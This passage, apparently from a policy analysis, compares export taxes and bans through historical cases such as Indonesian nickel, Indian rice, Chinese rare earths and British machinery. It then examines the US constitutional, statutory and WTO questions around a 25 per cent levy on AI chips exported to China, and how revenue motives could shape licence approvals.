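The same decree banned exports of bauxite, the ore of aluminium, but that ban failed. Buyers turned to neighbouring Malaysia instead of building smelters in Indonesia, and Malaysian output rose from 200,000 tonnes in 2013 to 20 million in 2015. Nickel buyers had fewer alternatives. An analyst told Fortune (2025) that the Philippines, the second-largest producer, has lower-grade ore.

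The world price of nickel rose by about half in the months after Indonesia first banned exports of nickel ore, but had fallen below its starting point by 2015. In the long run, the ban increased the supply of nickel. Indonesian smelters produced so much that the price dropped from almost $26,000 a tonne in 2022 to under $16,000 in late 2024, and mines in other countries closed, according to the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy. By 2025 Indonesia was mining two-thirds of the world's nickel.

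The European Union challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization (WTO), and a panel ruled against Indonesia in November 2022. Indonesia appealed to a body that had no working judges, so the ban stayed in place.

### Indian rice

India also tried a tax first. In September 2022 it put a 20 per cent export duty on most ordinary white rice to hold down prices at home. According to the government, exports of this rice over the next seven months were a quarter higher than a year earlier, at 4.2 million tonnes. The government blamed high world prices, which made exporting profitable despite the duty.

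On 20 July 2023 India banned exports of non-basmati white rice, with exceptions for governments that asked for supplies. Five weeks later it put a 20 per cent export duty on parboiled rice because traders had begun exporting more of it.

In August officials said that some exporters were already evading the ban by shipping white rice under the customs codes for parboiled and basmati rice. The government responded by setting a minimum price of $1,200 a tonne for basmati exports, much more than white rice was worth.

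India had been supplying about 40 per cent of the world's rice exports. The United Nations' index of rice prices rose by almost 10 per cent in August 2023, to its highest level in 15 years. India's total rice exports fell by about a quarter in the year to March 2024, while Thailand and Pakistan sold more. India lifted the ban in September 2024 and the duty on parboiled rice the following month, and soon regained its customers. A ban of 14 months gave rival growers little time to expand and little reason to expect the extra demand to last.

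### Estimates from many countries

One case is not enough to separate the effect of an export tax from that of a poor harvest or a rise in world prices. In *Trade Effects of Export Taxes*, Solleder (2013) tried to isolate the tax's effect using data on 20 countries that had changed their export taxes. For each country, Solleder compared two years between 2000 and 2011, using detailed product categories and exports to 169 trading partners. Solleder used a gravity model, which explains trade by the size of the two economies and the cost of trading between them. In effect, the model compares a country's sales of one product to one partner before and after a tax change, allowing for other changes in the partner's demand for that product.

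On average, a tax that added 1 per cent to the cost of an export reduced the quantity exported by 1.8 per cent. The next table applies Solleder's estimates to a tax of 25 per cent of the pre-tax price, assuming that the estimates hold for large taxes.

| Type of good | Fall in quantity for each 1% of tax | Fall from a 25% tax |
|---|---|---|
| All goods | 1.8% | 33% |
| Standardised goods, such as metals and grain | 2.4% | 41% |
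| Minerals, fish and wood | 5.5% | 71% |
| Goods that differ by producer | no measurable effect | unknown |

The averages include products that a country stopped or started selling to a partner. For products it sold to that partner in both years, the estimated effect was about twice as large.

Solleder also found that the value of exports fell less than the quantity, and concluded that prices rose and buyers bore part of the tax. This evidence is weaker, because the fall in value was not quite statistically significant and some of the recorded values probably included the tax. They were supposed to exclude it, but if they all did, the result implies that buyers paid more than the whole tax, which is hard to believe.

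Governments may tax goods because they are selling well, which would hide some of the tax's effect. Solleder found no correlation between tax rates and trade in the data, but did not test for this problem more thoroughly. The study also left out bans and quotas.

*The Role of Export Restrictions in Agricultural Trade* (Estrades, Flores and Lezama, 2017) covers taxes and other export restrictions, using data on 692 farm products and 109 countries from 2005 to 2013. It also uses a gravity model, and it accounts for the import tariffs that buyers were cutting at the same time. It finds clear effects on world prices in only a few of 33 product groups. Where taxes raised prices, they usually did so in the same year, while bans, quotas and licences usually raised them the year after.

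This study cannot show whether a complete ban works better than a tax. It grouped bans with quotas, licences and minimum prices, and it measured only trade that continued, so a ban that stopped every sale of a product would not appear in the results.

Estrades and colleagues also describe Argentina's heavy tax on soybeans in 2009. Exports still reached record levels in the next two years because world prices were high, much as India's exports did in 2022.

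### China's rare earths

Rare earths are a group of metals used in small amounts in magnets, electronics and weapons. In the 2000s China mined almost all of the world's supply. It limited exports with quotas and from 2006 also taxed them, at rates that reached 15 to 25 per cent for most products. Prices rose sharply only after China cut the quota by about 40 per cent in 2010, the year of a territorial dispute with Japan.

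Estimates of the price increase vary widely. Terauds reports that the prices of many rare earths doubled between 2010 and 2011. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025) reports that the prices foreign buyers paid rose 10- to 45-fold and stayed high for about five years. The estimates probably differ because they cover different metals and start from different dates, but on either estimate the quota cut had a much larger effect than the duties.

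Rare earth smuggling from China was extensive even before 2010. The Chinese government later acknowledged that from 2006 to 2008, other countries recorded 35 to 59 per cent more rare earth imports from China each year than Chinese customs recorded as exports. Epoch AI compared Malaysian and Chinese records in the same way to look for smuggled chips.

The United States brought a WTO case against China's rare earth export quotas and duties in March 2012, as did the European Union and Japan. China argued that it was conserving a limited resource, while the complainants said it was favouring its own manufacturers. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled against China in 2014. China had promised when it joined the WTO in 2001 to tax exports of only 84 listed products, which did not include rare earths. The Appellate Body also rejected China's argument that the quotas were a conservation measure. China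 removed both the quotas and the duties in 2015, about five years after the quota cut.

By then foreign companies had found other sources. Lynas opened a mine in Australia and Molycorp reopened one in California, although Molycorp went bankrupt in 2015 after prices fell. China now does about 60 per cent of the world's rare-earth mining but still about 90 per cent of the processing, which is toxic and takes years to set up elsewhere. Its dominance in processing let China restrict exports again in April 2025.

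Manufacturers also learned to use less rare earth material. Alfaro and colleagues compared industries that depended heavily on rare earths with others in the same country, before and after 2010. Outside China, the dependent industries filed many more patents for using rare earths efficiently or replacing them. Their exports also grew faster: an industry whose dependence was one standard deviation above average gained an extra 0.35 percentage points of export growth a year between 2010 and 2018.

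Growing worldwide demand for electronics and electric cars might explain part of that result, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, because dependent industries in China did not have similar growth. In the study's economic model, a Chinese export tax brings China large gains if technology stays the same. If foreign firms can innovate, China gains only modestly and other countries avoid almost all of their losses.

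### British machinery

Britain was the first country to mechanise cotton spinning, and it tried to keep the machines within its borders. It banned exports of some textile equipment from 1695, extended the ban to cotton machinery in 1774, and added tools for several other trades in the 1780s. A 1718 law already restricted the emigration of skilled workers. In *On the Exportation of Machinery* (1832), Charles Babbage wrote that the purpose was to stop foreigners from using British machines to compete with British manufacturers. He thought the policy sacrificed the interests of machine-makers to those of machine users.

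From the 1750s John Holker, an Englishman working for the French government, recruited British workers and obtained tools and samples, according to ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer*. Britain responded with further bans.

Jeremy (1977) studied the records of the Board of Trade, which coordinated Britain's export controls, and concluded in *Damming the Flood* that the controls became steadily more contradictory and impossible to enforce. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, an unsigned set of notes on Jeremy's article, adds that smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could buy insurance against discovery. Britain also had few officials abroad who could identify the people breaking the law.

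People could copy British machines abroad without smuggling them out. Samuel Slater, who had worked in an English mill, emigrated to the United States in 1789 and helped to build a spinning mill there from memory. Henry Wansey, an English manufacturer, toured an American mill in 1794 where, Garmon recounts, workers had built all the machinery on the spot from British models.

Richard Arkwright patented his spinning machine in 1769. A German mill was using the design by 1784, and Slater's mill opened in 1790, so the technology took roughly 15 and 21 years to spread. But new technology spread slowly in the eighteenth century even without controls, and nobody knows how much of the delay the ban caused.

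Parliament let skilled workers emigrate from 1824, and from 1825 the Board of Trade licensed some machinery exports case by case. By then foreign firms were competing with Britain in making the machines as well as using them. William Cockerill, a Lancashire mechanic, had started building textile machinery in what is now Belgium around 1799, and his family's business became one of the largest engineering firms in Europe. Parliament repealed the remaining ban in 1843.

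Restricting Britain's other exports may have helped its rivals too. Juhász (2015), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, studied the Napoleonic Wars, when a blockade kept British goods out of some parts of the French Empire more effectively than others. The better-protected regions built more mechanised spinning capacity, and the advantage lasted. This shows that French firms could mechanise while Britain's machinery ban was in force, and that they did so faster with less British competition. It does not measure the effect of the ban itself, because the blockade stopped yarn and cloth rather than machines.

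### Taxes and bans compared

| Good and instrument | Legal exports | Evasion | Government revenue | Rival supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English wool, tax | fell slowly | widespread | large | Spanish wool gained |
| English wool, ban | none | widespread | none | not known |
| Indonesian nickel ore, tax | reached a record in 2013 and resumed in 2017 | no estimate | some | little effect |
| Indonesian nickel ore, ban | none | perhaps 3% of earlier exports | none from ore | grew briefly, then shrank |
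| Indian white rice, tax | rose by a quarter | no estimate | some | little effect |
| Indian white rice, ban | fell to small official sales | false labelling | none | grew briefly |
| Chinese rare earths, tax and quotas | fell | widespread | some | new mines, and users needed less |
| British machinery, ban | few before 1825, then licensed | widespread | none | foreign machine-makers grew |

Bans reduced legal exports more reliably than taxes did. This comparison may understate how well taxes can work, though, because the rates were often low and governments tended to tax exports when foreign demand was strong. India imposed its ban because its tax had failed. A higher rate might have worked, but the government would have had to keep adjusting it as world prices changed.

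The record on evasion is less clear. Smugglers moved wool both under a tax of about 30 per cent and under a ban with severe penalties. Little ore seems to have been smuggled out under Indonesia's ban, probably because ore is bulky, cheap and hard to load in secret. The value of a good and the ease of hiding it appear to matter more than whether a government taxes or bans its export.

Only taxes raised money, and rarely much. Estrades and colleagues found that no country got more than 5 per cent of its public revenue from export taxes, although Argentina's government claimed about 10 per cent during the commodity boom of the 2000s. A ban instead benefits domestic buyers by lowering prices. The United States banned most crude oil exports from 1975 to 2015, and in the ban's later years American refiners profited from cheap domestic oil at producers' expense. If AI chips are scarce, a ban on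 selling them to China similarly helps American cloud companies.

Rival supply grew most when a restriction was severe, seemed likely to last, and affected a good that others could produce. Malaysian bauxite output grew under all three conditions, but Indonesia's high-grade nickel was hard to replace. A moderate tax encourages rivals less than a ban does. When Indonesia replaced its nickel ban with a tax in 2017, CRU expected Indonesia to win back sales from the Philippines and New Caledonia.

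### What carries over to AI chips

None of these governments relied on a tax to keep a technology from a rival, so history does not show whether a levy can do that. But India's 20 per cent duty had little effect once world prices rose, and a chip levy could fail in the same way during a shortage like that of 2026.

American policy in 2026 also resembled India's because it banned one grade of a product and charged for another. Indian traders responded by labelling the banned grade as a permitted one. The tests that H200s undergo before export make it harder to mislabel chips this way, because a laboratory can easily tell a Blackwell chip from an H200.

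Chips are much easier to hide than most of the goods in these cases. A single H200, at $27,000, is worth as much as nearly 400 tonnes of nickel ore at the ore's 2013 price. But wool and rice came from many farms, while most advanced AI chips come from a few companies, which makes the first sale easier to supervise.

The estimates for commodities may overstate how far a levy would reduce chip exports. A buyer of taxed copper can get the same metal from another country, but no other supplier offers an exact equivalent of an Nvidia chip. Solleder found no measurable effect for goods that differ by producer, but governments seldom tax such goods, so this is weak evidence that the true effect is zero.

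Copying an advanced chip is also far harder than copying a spinning machine. A skilled mechanic could build Arkwright's machine from memory, but someone with an H200 and its complete design would still need a factory like TSMC's to make another. Chip controls could therefore delay rivals for longer than Britain's ban did. A shorter delay would also be useful, since two years is half the time a chip is typically used for frontier training, which is four years.

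Manufacturers responded to the rare earth shortage by using less of the metals, and Chinese AI developers who cannot get enough chips have the same reason to look for training methods that need fewer. Those methods would remain useful after the controls ended, and other developers could copy them. A levy gives developers less reason to economise than a ban if it raises chip prices by less.

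## Whether an export levy is lawful

England, Indonesia and India all moved between taxing an export and banning it as circumstances changed, but the United States cannot do this as easily. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) gives the president broad power to ban exports of goods with military uses, but American law restricts charging for them in three ways. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, ECRA forbids fees for licence applications, and the law behind the 25 per cent chip tariff lets the president act only to adjust imports. A court could strike down the chip tariff on any of these grounds, but by early December 2026 nobody appeared to have brought such a challenge. Unlike American law, world trade law permits export taxes and restricts export bans.

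### The Export Clause

The Constitution's Export Clause provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported ..." Southern states that depended on crop exports might not have accepted the Constitution without it. The clause prohibits export taxes but not export bans, so it does not limit BIS's power to refuse a licence.

The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) describes two early cases that show how far the clause reaches. In *Fairbank v. United States* (1901), the Supreme Court struck down a tax on bills of lading, the documents that accompany shipments, for exported goods because taxing the document amounted to taxing the export. In *Peck v. Lowe* (1918), the Court upheld a tax on the net income of a company that mainly exported, because all corporations paid the same tax and it applied to profits rather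 than to goods on their way abroad.

*United States v. IBM* (1996) concerned a tax on premiums paid to certain foreign insurers, which IBM owed when it insured shipments to its foreign subsidiaries. The Supreme Court rejected the government's argument that it could tax goods in export transit if the tax was general and did not single out exports. Applying a chip levy to domestic sales as well would therefore not make it lawful on chips leaving the country.

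The clause does allow a user fee, a charge for a service the government provides. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), about a harbour tax of 0.125 per cent of the value of cargo. The Court ruled that exporters did not have to pay it, because the value of a cargo is a poor measure of how much its owner uses a port. That tax would have been $34 on a $27,000 H200 chip, compared with $6,750 for the chip tariff if charged on the same value.

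A fixed charge per chip would be no safer, because the total would still depend on the number of chips exported. A federal appeals court's version of the test asked whether a charge depended on the quantity or value of the exports, and how closely it was connected to the government's services. Vivian Dong, a lawyer at an advocacy group that opposes the chip charges, discusses this version in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (2026).

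The administration does not appear to have defended the chip tariff as a user fee. Its best argument is that the tariff is not a tax on exports, because importers owe it when chips enter the United States, whether or not the chips later leave. The Congressional Research Service adds that the taxed chips and the exported chips may not match exactly, because some chips for domestic use might not qualify for an exemption, and a chip made in an American factory could go to China untaxed.

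The Heritage Foundation's *Export Taxation Clause* lists *Nufarm America's v. United States* (2008), an appeals court case that gives the government some support. Nufarm had imported chemicals duty-free on condition that it re-export them. When it exported products made from them to Canada, trade rules made the duty payable. The court treated this as a duty on the original import and upheld it. The same court would hear an appeal about the chip tariff.

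But Nufarm chose to bring its chemicals into the United States, and companies that kept such chemicals there paid the duty too. H200s bound for China enter the country only because BIS requires it. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that the new licensing policy covers only exports from the United States, and that BIS still presumes it will deny shipments sent directly from Taiwan. The laboratory needs to test only a sample of each batch, yet every chip has to enter the country and is subject to the charge.

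The 25% Section 232 tariff exempts almost all chips that stay in the United States. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026) describes it as applying to chips not intended for American use, and Reason's *Trump's 25 Percent Tariff on Chip Imports Is Really an Export Tax* calls it a constitutional workaround.

The challengers seem to have the better argument, because in cases like *Fairbank* the Supreme Court has judged a charge by what it does rather than by its label. But the Court has not considered a case in which one government rule causes goods to enter the country and another taxes them for entering.

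### Chips shipped straight from Taiwan

The Export Clause covers articles "exported from any State". Many of the H20s covered by the 2025 deal would have gone from Taiwan to China without entering the United States, and William Reinsch argued at CSIS that this could put them outside the clause. Dong accepts that some cases limit the clause to goods leaving American soil, but notes that the Supreme Court has not directly decided the question.

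The clause's wording and history both favour Reinsch's reading. The states that demanded the clause wanted to protect what they produced and shipped themselves. An American company designs the H20, but the article shipped is a chip made in Taiwan. Reinsch was less convinced by the argument that a share of revenue differs from a tax on the chips themselves, and expected courts to reject it.

The 15 per cent charge on H20s could therefore be reasonably defended under the Export Clause, but no law authorised it. Gooding reported that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, testified that he told the administration Nvidia would not pay because "there's no regulation, no statute". A statute does authorise the 25 per cent tariff, but to use it the administration had to bring the chips into the United States. The chips are then exported from a state when they leave, which makes the tariff harder to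 defend under the Export Clause than the earlier charge.

### The bar on licence fees

ECRA forbids any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of an application for an export licence. No court appears to have interpreted this rule, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Opponents of the tariff can argue that "in connection with" is broad enough to cover a charge collected under a different statute. The President announced the H200 approvals and the 25 per cent charge together, and the tariff and the licensing rule took effect on the same day. Dong argues that the government has merely changed where the charge is paid, from the licensing office to customs.

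The government could reply that the rule lists three steps for handling an application, none of which triggers the tariff. BIS can grant a licence without anyone paying anything, and the importer owes the tariff only if it imports chips. The licensing rule does not mention the charge. The government can also repeat its point that the licence requirement and the tariff overlap imperfectly, since a chip made in the United States would need a licence for China but would not incur the tariff.

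The same question arose over the 15 per cent deal. In Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions*, a BIS official said that the licences did not list the payment as a condition. Thea Kendler, who had run export licensing under President Biden, thought the legal authority was murky even for a side deal outside the licensing process. But President Trump had publicly described telling Jensen Huang, "I want you to pay us as a country something," in return for permission to sell. That remark makes it hard to argue that the payment was unconnected to the licences. The tariff is less directly connected to them.

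A challenger would also have to persuade a court to hear the claim. ECRA exempts BIS from the law people normally use to challenge federal agencies. Dong argues that courts can still step in when an agency breaks a clear and mandatory prohibition, and that two earlier suits against BIS failed because the plaintiffs could not point to one. A judge may decide that any breach was not clear enough if lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether the fee bar covers an import duty. A suit against the tariff itself might avoid this problem, since the tariff rests on another statute.

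### Section 232 and the power to adjust imports

Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president "adjust the imports" of a product if the Commerce Secretary finds that they threaten national security. In *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG* (1976), which concerned imported oil, the Supreme Court held that this power includes charging licence fees. The fees made foreign oil more expensive to reduce imports.

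*Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* concerned a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president "regulate" imports and exports in an emergency. On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that this power does not include imposing tariffs.

The decision helps the chip tariff in that the majority contrasted the emergency law with Section 232, which mentions duties and lets the president take whatever action "he deems necessary" to adjust imports. But the majority called *Algonquin* a limited holding and declined to extend it. Three of the six justices in the majority added that the president needs especially clear authority for measures of great economic importance. That requirement is unlikely to matter here, because the chip tariff could have raised at most about $820 million from Nvidia by late October 2026, while the government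 had credited the emergency tariffs with reducing the deficit by $4 trillion.

The Court rejected the government's further argument that a power to prohibit trade must include the milder power to tax it. An economist might accept that argument, since a high enough levy has the same effect as a ban, but the Court held that tariffs are "different in kind, not degree" from the other powers in the emergency law. By the same reasoning, BIS's power to refuse a licence does not include a power to charge for one.

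Whether Section 232 covers the chip tariff depends on whether the tariff adjusts imports. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the administration may instead be "adjusting imports to impose tariffs". Few if any of the China-bound chips would enter the United States without the BIS rule, so the rule and the tariff together increase imports. The Commerce Secretary had found that the United States depended too heavily on foreign chips. Taxing chips that are only passing through does little to reduce that dependence, particularly when nearly all the chips that Americans use are exempt.

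The timing also supports the challengers' case. News of a revenue-sharing deal emerged in August 2025, four months before the Secretary's report. The government still had not published that report by March 2026. Teter testified that Trump had asked how charges of 5, 10, 15 and 25 per cent would affect Nvidia's business. This suggests the rate came from a negotiation over sales rather than from the Secretary's findings about imports.

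The tariff's technical limits point the same way. Pillsbury lists two narrow ranges:

- processing performance between 14,000 and 17,500, with memory bandwidth of 4,500 to 5,000 gigabytes a second
- processing performance between 20,800 and 21,100, with memory bandwidth of 5,800 to 6,200 gigabytes a second

The H200 falls in the first range and AMD's MI325X in the second. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which American data centres depend on much more, are too powerful for either range.

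The government's best reply is that the tariff rewards domestic production, because a chipmaker could avoid it by making its China-bound chips in the United States. The day after the proclamation, the United States announced an agreement with Taiwan that fits this aim. While a Taiwanese company builds an American chip factory, it may import up to 2.5 times the factory's planned capacity without paying Section 232 duties. Reason notes that TSMC might be able to use this allowance for H200s, and the government would then collect nothing on them.

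Courts have usually deferred to presidents on Section 232, although the Supreme Court told judges in 2024 to rely less on agencies' readings of the law. Because the statute is so broad, the government probably has a better chance of winning on Section 232 than on the Export Clause.

### Why nobody has sued

A court will hear these arguments only from a person or company with standing, meaning one that the charge has injured and that a ruling could help. Nvidia and AMD clearly have standing if they pay the tariff, but the government could refuse them licences if they sued and won.

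In the earlier example with plentiful chips, the single seller made a profit of $8.45 billion with the 25 per cent levy and $12.15 billion without it. Winning in court would therefore be worth up to $3.7 billion, but if the seller then lost its licences, it would lose the entire $8.45 billion. It should sue only if it thinks it has at least a 70 per cent chance of keeping the licences after a win. Peter Harrell, a former White House official, predicted in 2025 that Nvidia and AMD would not sue because they had agreed to the deal, but that other exporters would if such fees became common.

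Dong argues that many others could sue: rival chipmakers, cloud companies that rent chips to Chinese customers, American AI developers, buyers facing shortages, trade associations and some states. But chip exports would injure most of them, and the tariff, if it has any effect, reduces those exports. If a court struck down only the tariff, Nvidia would have more reason to sell to China and these plaintiffs would be worse off. So they would have to persuade the court to cancel the licences as well. Dong answers that Trump's statements show he would not have allowed the sales without the payments. A judge might not accept this, because the licensing rule never mentions the payments.

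States might have standing because they would lose tax revenue if the tariff reduced Nvidia's profit. A state collects its tax rate times the company's income times the share of the company's sales made in the state. With a hypothetical tax rate of 9 per cent and sales share of 2 per cent, a $600 million charge that Nvidia paid entirely from profit would cost the state about $1.1 million. The state would lose more, however, if the government responded by stopping the exports. Chinese buyers who pay higher prices could probably sue too, but they have even less reason to put the licences at risk.

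Nvidia's decision to stop shipping makes a challenge even harder, because a plaintiff who wants a court to block a future charge must show that the harm is imminent. Importers could still claim refunds of duty they had already paid, generally within two years, which gives Nvidia until 2028 to file a claim.

Court cases so far have addressed the arrangement only indirectly. Two shareholders sued Nvidia in January for records of the payment agreements, but they did not ask the court to cancel the deal (Montgomery, 2026, *Nvidia Sued In Del. For US 'Tax' On Chip Deal With China*). In a chip smuggling case in Houston, a judge ordered prosecutors to produce internal White House communications on China chip policy, then withdrew the order in June (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records*).

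States are willing to challenge tariffs that affect importers throughout the economy, but the chip tariff affects very few companies. Twelve states joined the litigation over the emergency tariffs, and 25 sued in August over new tariffs on 60 trading partners, as JURIST's *Multistate coalition files lawsuit in CIT challenging Trump administration global tariffs* (2026) reported.

In November, the senior Democrats on the two congressional tax committees opened an investigation into the administration's dealings with Nvidia, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*. In early December, Representative Gregory Meeks accused Nvidia and Trump of violating the constitutional limits on export fees, as Shilov reported in *Congressman accuses Nvidia, Trump of violating constitutional restrictions on GPU export fees* (2026). If nobody with standing sues, Congress's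 response may determine in practice whether the president can charge for exports.

### What a lawful levy could look like

Congress could remove two of the three obstacles by ordinary legislation. It could repeal ECRA's fee bar, and it could either widen Section 232 or pass a new tax. A tax that breaches the Export Clause would require a constitutional amendment, which needs the support of two-thirds of both houses and three-quarters of the states.

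| Type of charge | What Congress would have to do | Export Clause | Likely effect on exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on chips exported from the United States | amend ECRA and authorise the tax | forbids it | not applicable |
| User fee for licensing | amend ECRA | allows it if it matches the cost of the service | very small |
| General tax on company profits | nothing, since one already exists | allows it | none |
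| Tax on Taiwan-made chips sold directly to China | pass the tax and amend ECRA if it is tied to licences | probably allows it, but no ruling | same as any levy at that rate |

The Justice Department's *Thomson v. United States Opposition* reads the harbour tax ruling as leaving room for a proper **user fee**, noting that exporters can still be made to pay a fair share of port costs. To use invented figures for chips, if reviewing and monitoring a licence for 50,000 H200s cost BIS $5 million, the fee would be $100 a chip, or less than 0.4 per cent of the price. It could pay for better licensing but would hardly discourage anyone from buying.

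A general profits tax is lawful under *Peck v. Lowe*, but it would not reduce exports, because it leaves the seller's most profitable price unchanged. Congress could try a special tax on profits from chip sales to China, but *Peck* would offer little protection because the tax would single out exports.

**Taxing sales made abroad** looks more promising. Congress could tax American companies on Taiwan-made chips that they deliver straight to China. BIS would have to start approving direct shipments and let laboratories test the chips outside the United States. The tax could not apply to chips exported from American factories, so a chipmaker might avoid it by making its China-bound chips in the United States. BIS could prevent that by refusing licences for those chips.

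BIS can already raise the cost of each export sale, much as a levy does, without collecting any money. It can require testing, inspections or tracking, and the exporter has to pay whoever does the work. Auctioning export licences would be legally riskier, because ECRA's ban on fees would probably cover the winning bid, and so would the Export Clause if the chips were shipped from the United States.

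Some members of Congress want to restrict sales rather than legalise a charge on them. One bill, H.R. 6875, would generally forbid licences to export certain chips to China and other countries of concern unless Congress enacted a joint resolution approving each licence.

### World trade law

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods, treats levies more favourably than bans. Article XI prohibits most export bans, quotas and restrictive licences, but not "duties, taxes or other charges". China's duties on rare earths broke the rules only because China had promised, on joining the WTO, to limit such duties. The United States made no such promise.

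The charge would have to be a genuine export duty, however. Article VIII limits other fees connected with exporting to the approximate cost of the service provided, a rule similar to the American user-fee test.

A levy on chips for China alone raises a further problem, because Article I requires a member to treat exports to all other members equally, including in the duties it charges on them. The United States could charge every country the same levy, but its allies would then pay it too. Otherwise, the United States would have to rely on Article XXI, which allows a member to take action it considers necessary for its essential security in certain circumstances, such as an emergency in international relations.

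The United States already needs that exception to defend its chip bans, which China challenged at the WTO in December 2022. The exception fits a levy less well, because a government that lets a rival buy chips for a fee will struggle to explain why its security requires the fee. The government could argue that a higher price reduces the number of chips sold, but this would be more convincing if it had set the rate according to the harm from the sales.

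Successive American administrations have argued that each country judges its own security needs. WTO panels have disagreed since 2019, and in 2022 they ruled against American steel and aluminium tariffs imposed under Section 232. A ruling against the chip levy might change little, since the United States could appeal to the WTO's appeals body, which has no members, as Indonesia did to keep its nickel export ban.

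The American tariff is formally an import duty. The United States has promised other WTO members not to charge import duties on computers and their parts, the customs categories that cover these chips. A 25 per cent import duty breaks that promise unless the security exception applies. By presenting the charge as an import duty to get around its Constitution's ban on export taxes, the United States gave up the freedom that the GATT allows for export duties.

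### Taiwan, the Netherlands and the European Union

Other governments in the supply chain face fewer constitutional obstacles. Taiwan, for example, has no equivalent of the Export Clause. It requires licences for exports of strategic technology and already collects a trade promotion fee of about 0.04 per cent on most exports. Its legislature would have to pass a new law to impose a substantial tax on chips. Taiwan could then tax H200s shipped directly to China, but the revenue would go to Taiwan rather than the United States.

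EU law lets a member state require export licences for sensitive goods on public security grounds, and the Dutch government has done so since 2023 for some of ASML's chipmaking machines. An export duty on those machines would need EU legislation, because only the EU can set taxes on trade with non-EU countries.

The effect of a levy on American chips depends partly on what these governments do. If TSMC could freely make advanced chips for Huawei, or ASML could freely sell China its best machines, Chinese companies would have more alternatives to the taxed chips. The levy would then do more to help Huawei and less to limit China's computing power. Japan's policy also matters because Nikon and Canon make some of the older types of lithography machine.

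Governments that tax the same chip can also reduce each other's revenue. In the first section's invented market, competing sellers supply chips at $20,000 each. A single government maximising its revenue would charge a levy of $15,000 per chip, which would lead to sales of 300,000 chips and raise $4.5 billion. If the United States and Taiwan each set a levy to maximise their own revenue, each would charge $10,000, because neither would count the revenue the other loses when its levy reduces sales. Buyers would pay $40,000 per chip and buy only 200,000, and the two governments would collect $4 billion between them. Both would earn more if they agreed on a total levy of $15,000 and split it, but 100,000 more chips would reach China.

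## What a levy does to the motives of governments and sellers

In the last example, the United States and Taiwan each set a levy to raise as much money as possible. Critics fear that a real government would do the same, and would approve more sales, and riskier ones, because it earned money from each. Sworn testimony from December 2026 suggests that the American rate of 25 per cent came from bargaining over money rather than from an estimate of harm. But the sums were too small for the federal budget to depend on them, and officials have also traded away bans for things other than money.

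### Why revenue could distort approvals

The Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, made the argument most fully after the 15 per cent deal of 2025. Gresser (2025), in *‘Export control’ decisions ought to be made on ‘national security’ grounds*, warned that officials might approve a dangerous sale because it brings in money, or hold up a harmless one because the company won't pay. Once officials and companies know that money eases approval, corruption becomes more likely.

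A levy moves part of the profit on a chip sale from the seller to the government. In the earlier example with plentiful chips, a seller who pays no levy earns $27,000 on each exported chip. Under a 25 per cent levy, the seller earns $19,500 and the government $8,500. The seller has less reason to lobby for each licence, and the government has more reason to grant it. An official who already cared as much about Nvidia's profit as about tax revenue would decide much as before. One who cared only about tax revenue would now count each refused chip as $8,500 lost.

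A percentage levy also raises the most money per chip from the most powerful chips. An eight-chip B300 server has an American list price of about $550,000, or roughly $69,000 per chip, so a 25 per cent levy would bring in about $17,000 per chip. The same levy on a $27,000 H200 brings in $6,750. Officials who wanted revenue would therefore gain two and a half times as much from approving the sale of a B300, the more dangerous chip, as from approving the sale of an H200.

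AI chips are also worth far more than most goods that need an export licence. Gresser notes that BIS decided 37,943 applications in the 2023 fiscal year, covering exports worth $26.7 billion, or about $700,000 per application. At $27,000 each, the 880,000 AI chips that BIS had approved for Chinese companies by May 2026 would be worth about $24 billion. An administration seeking revenue could concentrate on applications to export AI chips and ignore nearly all the others.

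The approvals are some evidence against the worry that BIS approves sales for the revenue. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell 3.4 million chips, and a levy of $6,750 each on the 2.5 million that BIS had not approved would have raised $17 billion. The companies may have asked for more than they could sell, but an office that cared only about revenue would have had little reason to withhold approval.

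### The rate that raises the most money

The levy rate that raises the most money is generally different from the rate that reflects harm. The table uses the same invented market as before. When chips are plentiful, exporting one costs the seller the $6,000 needed to make it. When they are scarce, it costs the seller a $30,000 American sale.

| Levy as a share of the buyer's price | Revenue if chips are plentiful | Revenue if chips are scarce |
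|---|---|---|
| 15% | $2.2 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 25% | $3.7 billion | $2.1 billion |
| 31% | $4.6 billion | $2.2 billion (the maximum) |
| 50% | $7.2 billion | none |
| 74% | $9.5 billion (the maximum) | none |

Under the earlier formula for a dominant seller, the rate that reflects harm equals the revenue-maximising rate only if each chip does about $17,000 of harm when chips are plentiful, or $13,500 when they are scarce. A government that wants to maximise revenue charges too much if the harm is lower, so too few chips are exported, and charges too little if the harm is higher.

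Suppose chips are plentiful and each one exported does $40,000 of harm. The best levy rate is 87 per cent, at which the seller exports 117,000 chips. A government trying to maximize revenue charges 74 per cent, and exports rise to 307,000. The Treasury collects $9.5 billion instead of $5.4 billion, but once the harm is subtracted from American income, the country loses $1.4 billion instead of gaining $0.8 billion.

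Below the revenue-maximising rate, however, a government has reason to raise the levy whether it wants more money or fewer exports. The World Health Organization estimates that a 10 per cent rise in cigarette prices cuts smoking by about 4 per cent in rich countries, so a higher cigarette tax usually brings in more money while reducing smoking. The American charge of 25 per cent on chips was below the revenue-maximising rate in both columns of the table. A government more intent on revenue would have charged more, and exports would have been lower unless it also approved more buyers.

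### When governments come to depend on the money

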